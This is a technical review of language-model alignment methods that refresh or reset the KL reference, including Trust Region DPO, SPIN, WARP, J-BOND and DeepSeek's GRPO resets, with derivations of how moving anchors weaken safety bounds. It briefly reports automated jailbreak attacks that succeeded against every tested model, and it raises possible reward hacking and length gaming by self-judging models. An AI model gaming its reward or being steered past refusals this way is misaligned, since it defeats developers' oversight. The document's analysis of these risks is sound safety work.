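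*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect preferred responses to lose probability during training, building on work by Rafailov and colleagues. The log-ratio log(π/π_ref), averaged over the reference's own samples, equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π). It starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the learner differs from the reference. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses, so these resemble its samples and tend to lose probability along with them. Training could lower the probability of only the rejected responses, but in practice the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses usually fall.

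They suspect the model then has trouble recovering. As σ(−βg) shrinks, the loss surface also flattens, which could leave training stuck in a phase where preferred responses keep losing probability. To test this, they trained a small recurrent network on three short action sequences, then ran DPO on one pair of them. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the pair. When they updated the reference during training, the preferred sequence gained probability and those outside the pair lost it.

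### Trust Region DPO

The method that Gorbatovski and colleagues propose, Trust Region DPO, starts with the learner and the reference as the same SFT checkpoint. It then updates the reference in one of two ways. The soft update blends the two sets of weights after every training step:

θ_ref ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_ref.

The hard update copies the learner's weights into the reference every τ steps. With α = 0, the soft version is ordinary DPO.

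Copying the learner into the reference sets g to zero for every pair and restores σ(−βg) to 0.5. It also removes the earlier movement from the loss. In the example above, the preferred response's log-probability after its 20-nat fall becomes the new baseline, and the loss no longer rewards reversing the fall. The soft update with α = 0.6, one of the recommended settings, has nearly the same effect, because the reference trails a steadily moving learner by less than one step after each blend.

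The researchers applied the same updates to two relatives of DPO. IPO uses a squared loss with a target gap of exactly 1/(2β), and KTO trains on single responses labelled good or bad rather than on pairs. With their β of 0.01 for IPO, the target gap is 50 nats, and each time the learner is copied into the reference, the loss allows another 50.

They first trained Pythia models of three sizes on helpful and harmless dialogue and on summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared 500 responses from each model with those from ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentage of wins and losses for Trust Region DPO; the rest were ties.

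| Model and task | Soft update, α = 0.6 | Hard update, τ = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, dialogue | 42.4 to 32.4 | 39.8 to 36.8 |
| 2.8B, summaries | 46.4 to 41.8 | 47.4 to 42.0 |
| 6.9B, dialogue | 35.0 to 40.6 | 39.6 to 37.4 |
| 6.9B, summaries | 40.0 to 47.8 | 49.4 to 41.0 |
| 12B, dialogue | 40.0 to 36.0 | 39.4 to 34.2 |
| 12B, summaries | 43.8 to 45.0 | 42.0 to 45.6 |

Trust Region DPO won eight of the twelve comparisons, including all four at the smallest size but only half at the larger sizes. The summarization results are also hard to interpret. With the listed dataset and a batch size of 128, a run takes about 573 steps, so the only hard update comes about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate has decayed almost to zero. A single update that late seems unlikely to explain an 8-point margin.

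The results for Llama 3 8B are stronger. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 18.2 percent with ordinary DPO to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones. IPO improved even more, from 14.4 to 29.5 with soft updates and 28.1 with hard ones. When training started from Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, DPO improved only from 40.3 to 43.5 and 42.8. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO and IPO baselines from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them, so small differences in setup may account for part of the gain.

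These runs replaced the reference with the current policy every 32 steps, or about 14 times in a 478-step run. Because exponential tilts multiply, fifteen stages with the same preferences have the same exact optimum as one run at β/15. Training in 32-step stages stops well short of that optimum, but β no longer limits how far the policy can move from the SFT model.

The best settings were close to ones that failed. On Llama 3, scores rose with α up to 0.8, but training became unstable at 0.9. Hard updates worked best every 32 steps and were unstable at intervals below 16. An interval of 64 steps worked well for DPO on Llama 3, but on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model it lost to ordinary DPO by 51.0 percent to 29.6. With KTO, it lost by 88.0 percent to 2.6.

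### Better quality at a greater distance

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested whether updating the reference reduces over-optimization. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models at several values of β and measured each model's KL divergence from the original SFT model, regardless of its latest reference. GPT-4 then rated responses to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

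At low divergence, the methods scored about the same. As divergence grew, ordinary DPO began to decline sooner, while Trust Region DPO reached a higher peak. Lowering β in ordinary DPO did not give the same improvement, and Ackermann and colleagues later found much the same for resets in reinforcement learning. At equal divergence, Trust Region DPO also gave shorter responses, except in one setting where the model repeated words.

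To see where the probability went, the researchers compared ordinary DPO at β = 0.01 with Trust Region DPO at β = 0.03, settings that put both models equally far from the SFT model. Trust Region DPO left both the preferred and the rejected responses with more probability. They conclude that keeping probability from shifting to responses outside the data matters more than suppressing the rejected ones. This supports their explanation of why a fixed reference causes problems.

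This result is good evidence that a learner can move further from its SFT model without losing average quality, but much weaker evidence about safety, because average ratings on 150 prompts can't reveal a harmful response that appears once in 10,000 responses. The researchers also ran two automated jailbreak attacks, which search for prompts that make a model comply with forbidden requests. One succeeded every time against every model, and the best single template from the other succeeded on 94 to 99 percent of questions. Because ordinary DPO was already that vulnerable, the attacks could detect almost no further erosion of refusals.

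### New portions of old data

Methods that train in rounds often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the new reference. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to isolating that effect. It splits existing preference data into portions and runs DPO on one portion at a time, using the model from each step as both the reference and the starting point for the next.

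They argue that a better reference raises the lower bound on the learner's log-odds of preferred over rejected responses, since DPO pushes these log-odds above the reference's. On one dataset, the SFT model's average log-odds were −38.6, and a step of DPO on different data raised them to −25.1. The bound concerns recorded pairs, and even the improved reference gave the rejected response more probability on average.

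In the sDPO experiment, an SFT version of SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, averaged 69.51 on four benchmarks. DPO on all the data at once raised this to 72.67, and sDPO with the easier dataset first raised it to 74.31. With the same data split at random, sDPO scored 72.56, slightly below ordinary DPO, so refreshing the reference was not enough to improve this average. The order of the data mattered, but the paper does not report a run with that order and a fixed reference, which would show whether refreshing helped at all.

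Another experiment kept the original SFT model as the starting point while refreshing the reference. The learner then begins each step behind its reference. At β = 0.1, a pair with the average shortfall of 13.5 nats starts with a loss of about 1.58, instead of the 0.69 it would have if the learner and reference were identical. Training was more stable when the starting point and the reference were updated together.

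Kim and colleagues also warn about borrowing a reference model. A model that had already trained on the second dataset had average log-odds of 84.35 on it, a sign of overfitting. A developer who adopts an open model as the reference may not know whether it was trained on the same pairs.

### Models that judge their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write and judge its own training data. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 examples of judging answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The best and worst answers formed a pair for DPO, and the trained model repeated the process in the next round. Each round refreshed the data, the judge and the starting weights. The standard form of iterative DPO also refreshes the reference each round.

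The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94 percent after the supervised stage to 15.38 and 20.44 percent after two rounds of DPO. The model's judgments also improved, and their agreement with human rankings of response pairs rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, criticizes self-rewarding models for not improving the judge, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The survey describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgments and trains on the results.

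Responses also grew longer, from an average length of 1,092 after the supervised stage to 1,552 and then 2,552 after the next two iterations. Judges tend to favour longer responses, so Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the improvement. Over the same rounds, scores fell from 57.5 to 53.1 on ARC-Challenge, a science test, and from 60.3 to 57.7 on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The researchers ran only three iterations, counting the supervised stage, did no safety evaluation and left open whether reward hacking occurs.

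A simple form of self-reward shows how such rounds can compound. In the version that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, which is also the reference. The exact optimum of a round is then

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( ln π_t(y)/β ) = π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β).

At β = 1, every round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Two responses at 0.6 and 0.4 move to about 0.69 and 0.31, then 0.84 and 0.16, then 0.96 and 0.04. After n rounds, the exponent is 2^n, whereas with a fixed reward the tilt would grow only in proportion to n. Repeated squaring makes rare responses rarer, including harmful ones, but it also reinforces whatever the model already does most often. Yuan and colleagues used written scores as the reward instead, so their model need not follow this formula.

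### Self-play against a fixed set of answers

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, refreshes the reference but keeps a fixed target. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from an SFT model and the examples used to train it. The example answer to each prompt is always the preferred response, and the previous round's model writes the rejected one. According to *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a toolkit that includes SPIN, the reference stays frozen during each round, and the trained weights replace it at the end.

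If D(y) is the share of example answers that are y and λ is the penalty weight, the exact optimum of one round is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · [ D(y)/π_t(y) ]^(1/λ).

Suppose λ = 2 and the model gives a response 16 times as often as the examples do. Ignoring the rescaling, one round reduces that factor to 4 and the next to 2. Once the model matches the examples, further rounds change nothing, whereas self-rewarding has no such stopping point. With λ below 1/2, rounds trained all the way to the optimum would overshoot by more each time, so convergence depends on training that stops short of it.

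On a 7-billion-parameter model, SPIN raised the average over a set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further SFT on the same dataset gave no lasting gain. Yuan and colleagues point out that the model stops improving once it writes as well as the people who supplied the answers. This limitation is attractive for safety because developers can inspect the answers before using them, but the answers must be trustworthy. Chen and colleagues describe theirs as human-generated, yet one they print begins "I don't have access to current data", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it.

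### New data with the original reference

The benefits of training in rounds don't depend on a new reference, because new responses judged by a separate model can correct the policy's mistakes. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently beat DPO on a fixed dataset, though generating and judging new responses took substantial resources. A separate preference model also judged those responses more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit preference model did.

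In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) treat the rounds as repeated attempts at a single KL-regularized problem, with the original model as the reference. Each round collects feedback on the learner's current responses, which improves its estimate of the reward in the region it has reached. The exact optimum, β and the limit on total divergence stay the same regardless of the number of rounds. They report that the method clearly beat ordinary DPO, so a developer can benefit from new data while keeping the original anchor.

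Meta took a different approach with Llama 3. Its 2024 report describes six rounds of SFT followed by DPO, each with new preference data and new model-written examples. It describes both the reward model and the SFT stage as starting from the pretrained checkpoint. If every round restarted there, as this implies, the final weights are the pretrained weights after only one SFT stage and one DPO stage, so the shifts from six rounds of DPO do not accumulate in them.

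Behaviour can still accumulate through the data, because SFT on the latest model's answers passes on any fault that the filters miss. But restarting the weights gives Meta a chance to remove bad examples before the next model learns from them, and a fault is harder to remove once it is in the weights.

The designs differ in what they refresh.

| Method | Response pairs | Reference policy | Judgments | Starting weights |
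|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Region DPO | Fixed | Blended with the learner or copied from it | Fixed | One continuous run |
| sDPO | Next portion of fixed data | Last step's model | Fixed | Last step's model |
| Self-rewarding models | New each round | Usually last round's model | Made by the current model | Last round's model |
| SPIN | Fixed preferred answers, new rejected ones | Last round's model | Example answers always win | Last round's model |
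| Fixed-reference iterative DPO | New each round | Original model | New each round | Make no difference to the exact optimum |
| Llama 3 | New each round | Presumably that round's SFT model | New each round | Pretrained model |

### Decline after several rounds

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested the effect of mistaken preference judgments when each round uses the previous round's model as the reference. They ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After each round, the model generated new responses, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers flipped a random share of the labels. They also tried a reference that blends the weights of all the policies so far, in proportions fitted to preference data. The table shows how often a GPT-4.1 nano judge preferred the trained models' responses to the SFT model's.

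| Flipped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with blended reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, refreshing the reference for three rounds did no visible harm. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the model peaked in the second round and then declined. The decline was steeper on prompts from a different dataset, where the win rate fell from 57.4 to 51.1 percent. With 70 percent flipped, most labels are wrong, so a model that learns them should get worse with any reference.

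The gain from blending suggests that the reference contributed to the decline, since both versions were trained with the same rate of label noise. An equal-weight blend also avoided the late drop, reaching 63.7 percent at 10 percent noise, so avoiding the drop did not require the fitted proportions. But Fu and Xue did not report a run that kept the SFT model as the reference in every round, so their experiment doesn't show whether a blended reference works better than the original one.

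*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* notes that DPO is sensitive to noisy labels because the policy serves as its own reward model and overfits the pairs. Random label errors still partly cancel, so they are also less harmful than a flaw that the judgments of every round share. For example, a shared preference for length would make responses grow longer, as they do in self-rewarding models, and labels that look clean would not reveal it.

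### Preference methods without a reference

Some preference methods use no reference model. SimPO, introduced by Meng, Xia and Chen in 2024, compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, with a fixed target margin between them. ORPO, from the same year, adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss. Both save the memory and computation that a reference model needs.

Without a reference, the loss does not measure how far the learner has moved. Only the learning rate, the number of steps and any other terms in the loss limit the movement. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes an older example, SLiC-HF, which stops pushing two responses apart once their log-probabilities differ by a set margin and adds an SFT loss on a good response. Such terms can keep the recorded answers likely, but they do not cap the probability of a harmful response that appears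 in none of the pairs.

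## Moving-average anchors

Copying the learner into the reference policy moves the anchor in jumps, while a moving-average anchor follows the learner gradually. After each training step, or every few steps, the training program blends the learner's weights θ into the anchor's:

θ_anchor ← ρ · θ_anchor + (1 − ρ) · θ.

The decay ρ is usually close to 1. At ρ = 0.99, the anchor is roughly an average of the learner over the last 100 updates. The starting checkpoint's weight in the anchor after t updates is ρ^t, which at this decay is 37 percent after 100 updates and 0.004 percent after 1,000. Gorbatovski and colleagues' soft update in Trust Region DPO uses the same formula with a much lower decay.

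### Why the average limits speed and not distance

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive how a learner moves when the penalty pulls it toward its own average. Take a single direction in the space of weights. Let g be the reward gradient in that direction, α the learning rate and δ the gap between learner and anchor. Near the anchor, the KL divergence is about λδ²/2, where the curvature λ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to the weights. The penalty then pulls the learner back with strength βλδ, so each step changes the learner by

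αg − αβλδ.

The anchor meanwhile closes a fraction 1 − ρ of the gap. Together, the two movements turn the gap δ into

(ρ − αβλ) · δ + αg.

The gap stops changing when this expression equals δ, which happens at

δ = αg / (1 − ρ + αβλ).

When the gap is constant, the learner moves at the same speed as the anchor, which is (1 − ρ)δ per step. Without a penalty, the learner would move by αg per step. The penalty slows it to a fraction (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + αβλ) of that speed.

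The reference is fixed when ρ = 1. The gap then settles at g/(βλ) and the speed falls to zero, because the penalty cancels the reward gradient. For any ρ below 1, the speed stays above zero as long as the gradient lasts.

With αβλ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.99, the learner settles at 0.01/0.11, or one eleventh, of its unpenalized speed. The table shows its distance from the starting checkpoint, measured in unpenalized steps.

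| Training steps | No penalty | Fixed reference | Moving-average anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 917 |

For the first ten steps, the two anchors are almost indistinguishable. By step 1,000, the learner is 99 units from its starting checkpoint but 9 from the moving-average anchor. If the quadratic approximation still held at that distance, the divergence from the starting checkpoint would be about 120 times the divergence in the training log.

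The logged divergence can rise when the learner slows down. In this example, raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the learner's speed from a half to an eleventh of the unpenalized speed. It also widens the gap from 5 units to 9, which more than triples the logged divergence.

The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, a quadratic KL divergence, and a gradient and curvature that barely change over the period in question. It also requires αβλ to be below 1 + ρ. Above that, the gap grows without limit, and between ρ and 1 + ρ the learner overshoots and oscillates before settling. Real gradients change direction, and they usually shrink as the reward approaches its maximum, so a real learner may well stop.

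With a moving-average anchor, the policy can stop only where the reward gradient is zero. Once the policy stops changing, the anchor catches up with it and the KL penalty falls to zero. The moving average therefore changes the path and speed of training, but the possible stopping points are the same as with no penalty.

Suppose developers find a flaw in the reward after 1,000 steps and remove it, so the gradient in that direction falls to zero. A fixed reference would then pull the learner all the way back to the starting checkpoint. A moving-average anchor would pull it back only from 99 to 91, because the anchor has followed the learner most of the way.

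### What the anchor contributed in Zhang and Ba's experiments

Zhang and Ba modified GRPO with a moving-average anchor and a new estimator of the KL penalty. Most estimators use only the sampled token. Their estimator, Top-k KL, computes the exact contribution of the k most likely tokens (32 in the main experiments) and samples one more token to estimate the rest. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven datasets.

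| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| GRPO with a fixed reference | 31.2 |
| GRPO with a moving-average anchor | 34.8 |
| The same, with Top-k reverse KL | 36.4 |
| The same, with Top-k reverse KL and a term favouring less likely tokens | 42.5 |
| The same, with Top-k forward KL | 42.3 |

The anchor alone accounts for 3.6 of the 11.1 points between GRPO and the last row, with a gain of 6.6 points on one dataset and 0.3 on another. The other 7.5 points came with the new estimator, but the forward-KL run also used half the learning rate, which may explain part of that gain. In a separate comparison where both runs used Top-k KL, a moving-average anchor with a decay of 0.99 outperformed a fixed reference, so the anchor seems to help with either estimator.

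The mathematics results don't allow this separation. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 43.0 percent on six benchmarks before training, 50.3 after GRPO and 52.8 after the new method. Zhang and Ba credit the anchor in their text, but in their table they label the run with the name of the combined method.

The penalty in these experiments was too weak to keep the learner close to its reference. With β = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the exact optimum could multiply the odds between two responses by as much as exp(1,000), even with a fixed reference. The penalty did stabilize training, which the researchers found would collapse without a small positive β.

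Reverse KL reached the highest score, but only with the extra term. Forward KL came close without it, but is less useful for safety because, like the SFT loss, it hardly penalizes a learner for adding something new. According to Zhang and Ba, GRPO's usual estimator also hardly penalizes additions, because its average value is the reverse KL but its gradient is that of the forward KL.

Their penalty also works token by token, counting only the divergence at each token and not the later divergence that the choice of token leads to. They argue that this suits long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards, but acknowledge that a penalty on the whole response fits the standard objective better. The exponential tilt is the optimum of that objective, so guarantees that rely on the tilt don't directly apply to a token-level penalty.

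### WARP

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) combined a moving-average anchor with two other kinds of weight averaging. They trained Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model, to score well on a reward model for conversation.

They first compared anchors. With the SFT model as a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the divergence from the SFT model reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and the researchers stopped the run. With a moving-average anchor and β = 0.1, the reward climbed past both plateaus. It was also higher at a given divergence from the SFT model, except at low divergence, where the fixed reference with β = 0.01 did equally well. The steady-gradient calculation predicts both the plateaus and the continued climb.

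WARP then merges several policies trained separately from the same starting weights. The main experiments merged two, which differed only in the order of their training prompts. Training had changed their weights in nearly perpendicular directions, and a plain average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is only 71 percent as long as either one. Ramé and colleagues instead used spherical interpolation, which restores the full length. The merged policy earned a higher reward than either of the policies it combined and diverged slightly more from the starting policy.

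Finally, WARP moves the merged policy back toward its starting weights, usually keeping 30 percent of the change. Near those weights, divergence grows with the square of the distance, so keeping 30 percent should leave roughly 9 percent of the divergence. WARP found that divergence did fall proportionally more than reward.

This last step directly reduces drift, but the procedure then repeats from the new weights, and each iteration moves back only toward its own starting point. If five iterations each produced the same merged change, the total drift kept would be 1.5 times that change. Ramé and colleagues also interpolate the final policy toward the original SFT weights, which is a stronger safeguard.

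In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, a slight preference counts as 0.5 and a strong one as 1.5. Training with the moving-average anchor alone scored 0.07, while one iteration of WARP scored 0.13, three scored 0.18 and five scored 0.17. Most of the advantage on this test therefore comes from merging and interpolation. On GSM8K, the model scored 66.8 percent after three iterations, and Google's own Gemma 1.1 release scored 55.6 percent.

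WARP averaged 10.6 percent accuracy in Zhang and Ba's search experiments, compared with 31.2 percent for ordinary GRPO. They attribute the gap to WARP's whole-response penalty, but WARP differs from GRPO in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Ramé and colleagues note that their reward model is accurate only near the SFT model, and that repeated training of this kind would need repeated safety assessment. Both points matter more with a moving anchor, because the penalty doesn't keep the learner where the reward model is accurate.

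### BOND

J-BOND, a practical version of Sessa and colleagues' repeated best-of-n training, uses n = 2 and replaces separate rounds with a moving-average anchor.

For each prompt, J-BOND draws one response from the learner and two from the anchor, and trains the learner to imitate the better anchor response. The learner's own response gets a reward of −ln 16 if both anchor responses beat it and 0 otherwise. A response at the median of the anchor's outputs, with rank 0.5, loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4. This equals ln 0.5, the logarithm of its rank. When the reward is the log rank, best-of-n is the exact KL-regularized optimum. The objective also includes a KL penalty toward the anchor.

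Training always pushes the learner to be slightly better than its anchor, and the anchor improves as it follows the learner. On Gemma 2B, the reward rose faster when the anchor followed more quickly, consistent with the formula for speed. On Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues compared a moving average with a decay of 0.98 to resets that copied the learner into the anchor every 50 steps. Rewards rose equally fast, but the moving average kept the learner significantly closer to the original reference policy. They attribute this advantage partly to less noise in training.

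An earlier test on news summaries was less favourable to moving anchors in general. The anchor there was a copy of the learner, refreshed every 1,000 steps. Runs aimed at best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 of the original model stopped improving, while the run with the moving anchor kept improving. But its reward at any given divergence was essentially the same as theirs, so the moving anchor did not improve the trade-off between reward and divergence.

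Sessa and colleagues report a "stable and linear KL increase" from the reference policy when training Gemma 7B with J-BOND. They consider it an advantage that developers don't have to choose a level of regularization in advance. With a quantilizer, however, a developer limits the risk by choosing that level.

The density ratio can also grow exponentially while KL grows linearly. Once the n in best-of-n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats to the divergence from the original model, but it doubles the maximum factor by which a response's probability can increase. If J-BOND completed one ideal round of best-of-2 every 50 steps, it would reach best-of-1,048,576 after 1,000 steps, with a total divergence of about 13 nats. Real training may be much slower, but each doubling would still make a harmful response with a high reward more likely.

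Google has used this method in released models. Sessa and colleagues state that J-BOND was used to train Gemma 1.1, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. They report that the larger Gemma 1.1 model did better than Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 in both safety and instruction following. A model trained against a moving anchor can therefore do well in safety tests, although the result doesn't show how much the anchor contributed. Because Gemma 1.1 was trained with J-BOND, the comparison between WARP and Gemma 1.1 is between two methods with moving anchors.

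### Elastic Reset

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) proposes resetting the learner to a moving average of its weights, whereas J-BOND and WARP move the reference. No penalty pulls the learner toward the average during training. At regular intervals, the training program replaces the learner's weights with the average and then replaces the average with the initial model.

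Each new average starts from the initial model, so every reset mixes some of the initial weights back into the learner. Suppose the average ends each cycle halfway between the initial model and the learner's latest position, and the learner moves one unit per cycle. Successive resets put the learner at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 units from the initial model, and it never gets more than two units away. With a faster average, the initial model's share is close to zero by the end of a cycle, so the reset undoes very little of the learner's movement.

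Elastic Reset can limit how far the learner drifts, as well as how fast, if the learner's movement per cycle is bounded. But the bound applies to weights, and a small change in weights can make a rare response much more likely.

The researchers tested the method on translation, on a sentiment task with film reviews and on a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B. They report that it achieves higher rewards with less drift than other methods and that the learner recovers quickly after each reset. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* argues that researchers should compare methods by the reward they achieve for a given amount of drift. That standard suits moving anchors too, since their training logs don't record total drift.

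### What a quantilization argument can use

Taylor's bound requires a limit on how much more likely the final model makes any response than a trusted distribution does. A moving-average anchor provides no such limit, because after enough updates it consists almost entirely of recent versions of the learner. The anchor is also untested when it comes into use, since each update produces a new network and tests of the individual checkpoints don't establish how their average behaves.

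Even as a limit on speed, the penalty is weakest where a safety argument most depends on it. In a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of one harmful response, let p be the probability of that response and d the amount by which its reward exceeds that of every other response. The gradient g is p(1 − p)d and the curvature λ is p(1 − p). With a fixed reference, the log-odds settle g/(βλ) = d/β above their starting value. This is exactly the shift that the exponential tilt produces, and it does not depend on how rare the response was.

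With a moving-average anchor, the penalty's effect does depend on how rare the response is. If ρ = 0.99 and α and β are set so that αβλ = 0.1 when the response's probability p is one half, the penalty slows the log-odds at that point to one eleventh of their unpenalized speed. At p = 0.0001, αβλ is only 0.00004 and the log-odds move at 99.6 percent of their unpenalized speed. The penalty doesn't halve the speed until p reaches about 2.6 percent. A rare response still spreads slowly at first because training seldom samples it.

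A moving average can still give developers more time to find problems they can test for. If the learner moves at one eleventh of the speed, tests run every 100 steps are about 9 units of movement apart instead of 100. This pace isn't guaranteed, because the speed is proportional to the gradient, so a flaw with a large reward moves the learner faster.

Developers can also set a stopping rule, measuring the divergence from a tested checkpoint during training and ending the run when it reaches a limit. The results of Ramé and colleagues suggest that training with a moving-average anchor would then reach a higher reward within the same limit than training with a fixed reference. But the limit comes from the stopping rule rather than the anchor, and like other limits on KL, it constrains rare events poorly. Measuring the divergence also takes some memory or computation. A moving average replaces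 the fixed reference in memory, as Zhang and Ba point out, so a developer who wants to measure total divergence has to keep the original model as well.

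## Reference resets in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Training a model to reason can take thousands of steps, during which the learner moves further from a fixed reference policy. Some developers periodically replace the reference with a copy of the learner, because long runs otherwise slow down or get worse. A recent theory supports this practice, showing that resets can let training reach the maximum reward much faster. This is a problem for the safety argument, because a quantilizer is designed to stop short of the maximum.

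### Stalled runs at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) resets the reference during training. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers found that the KL penalty toward a fixed reference can dominate the loss and slow the learner's updates. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from NVIDIA, describes a training run with these resets in detail.

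The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. They used GRPO with β = 0.0001 and, for most of the training, 16 responses per prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. GRPO therefore needs varied responses, and the researchers kept the KL penalty partly to preserve that variety.

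Training took eight consecutive runs. Validation scores fell toward the end of the first, and when the researchers extended that run anyway, accuracy on competition programming problems dropped sharply. For the second run, they made what they call a hard reset, copying the learner into the reference policy and clearing the optimizer's state, the running record of past gradients that shapes the next updates. Scores began to rise again with the same data and settings. The researchers reset when scores fell or levelled off, sometimes after a sudden jump in KL, rather than on a fixed schedule. They mention two more resets in the sixth and seventh runs.

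Compared with the starting model, average scores rose by 14.7 in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 54.8 in logic puzzles, 25.1 in science and 18.1 in instruction following, apparently in percentage points. The results section of *Scaling Up RL* gives somewhat higher figures for three of these. Part of the gain in logic puzzles comes from formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in a box instead of the tags specified in the prompt.

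The researchers mention hundreds of thousands of training steps but don't give a count for each run. They used about 16,000 GPU hours on 32 GPUs, which is about 500 hours of elapsed time. Even with 200,000 steps, each step would have taken only nine seconds on average, so they probably trained on far fewer batches than that.

The comparison between the extended first run and the second is good evidence that the hard reset helped. But it doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimizer, since both changed together. Later in training, the researchers also added data, changed the reward and drew more responses per prompt.

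### How a tiny penalty could dominate

A penalty with β = 0.0001 seems too small to dominate anything. With rewards between 0 and 1, the exact optimum under a fixed reference could multiply the odds between two responses by as much as exp(10,000), so the learner can't have been close to any limit set by that optimum.

The KL term's large share of the logged loss may partly be an artifact of how GRPO computes advantages. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the reward term stays near zero however accurate the model is. Even a small KL term can therefore make up most of the loss without causing most of the change in the weights.

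The reference's influence on training depends on the gradient of the KL penalty. For a sampled output, let u be the reference policy's probability divided by the learner's. NVIDIA estimated the divergence as u − ln u − 1, a formula already used in GRPO. Differentiating this estimate shows that the penalty pushes the output's log-probability up or down with strength β(u − 1), while the reward pushes it with strength equal to the advantage.

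If the output is more likely under the learner than under the reference, u lies between 0 and 1, and the penalty pushes the output's probability down with a strength of at most 0.0001, which is negligible beside the 1.73 for a correct answer in the example above. If the output is 20,000 times less likely under the learner, the penalty pushes its probability up with a strength of about 2, which outweighs the reward. A few such outputs could produce the sudden jumps in KL, though the researchers don't identify the cause.

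So the penalty mainly counteracts forgetting, as Zhang and Ba point out for this estimator. A reset also stops it from counteracting past forgetting, because the new reference, like the learner, assigns a low probability to whatever the learner has stopped doing.

### DeepSeek's replacements

DeepSeek included reference resets in GRPO when it introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The paper describes an iterative version in which each iteration begins by replacing the reference model with a copy of the model being trained. The researchers set the KL coefficient β to 0.04 and left the number of steps per iteration adjustable.

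Each iteration also ends by retraining the reward model on the learner's latest responses, with 10 percent older data mixed in. The stated reason is that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current learner. This retraining justifies the reset better than stalled progress does. The retrained reward model is likely to be most accurate near the learner's current outputs, so a penalty toward the current learner helps keep training where the reward can be trusted, although it doesn't make those outputs harmless.

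DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a β of 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps over 10,400 steps. The pretrained model was therefore the reference for less than 4 percent of the run, followed by 25 later checkpoints. If each stage reached its exact optimum, it would reweight its reference by exp(reward/β). These factors multiply, so the 26 stages together would have the same optimum as a single stage with a β of about 0.00004.

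The accuracy of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek doesn't compare this with training that uses a fixed reference, so how much of the gain came from the resets is unknown.

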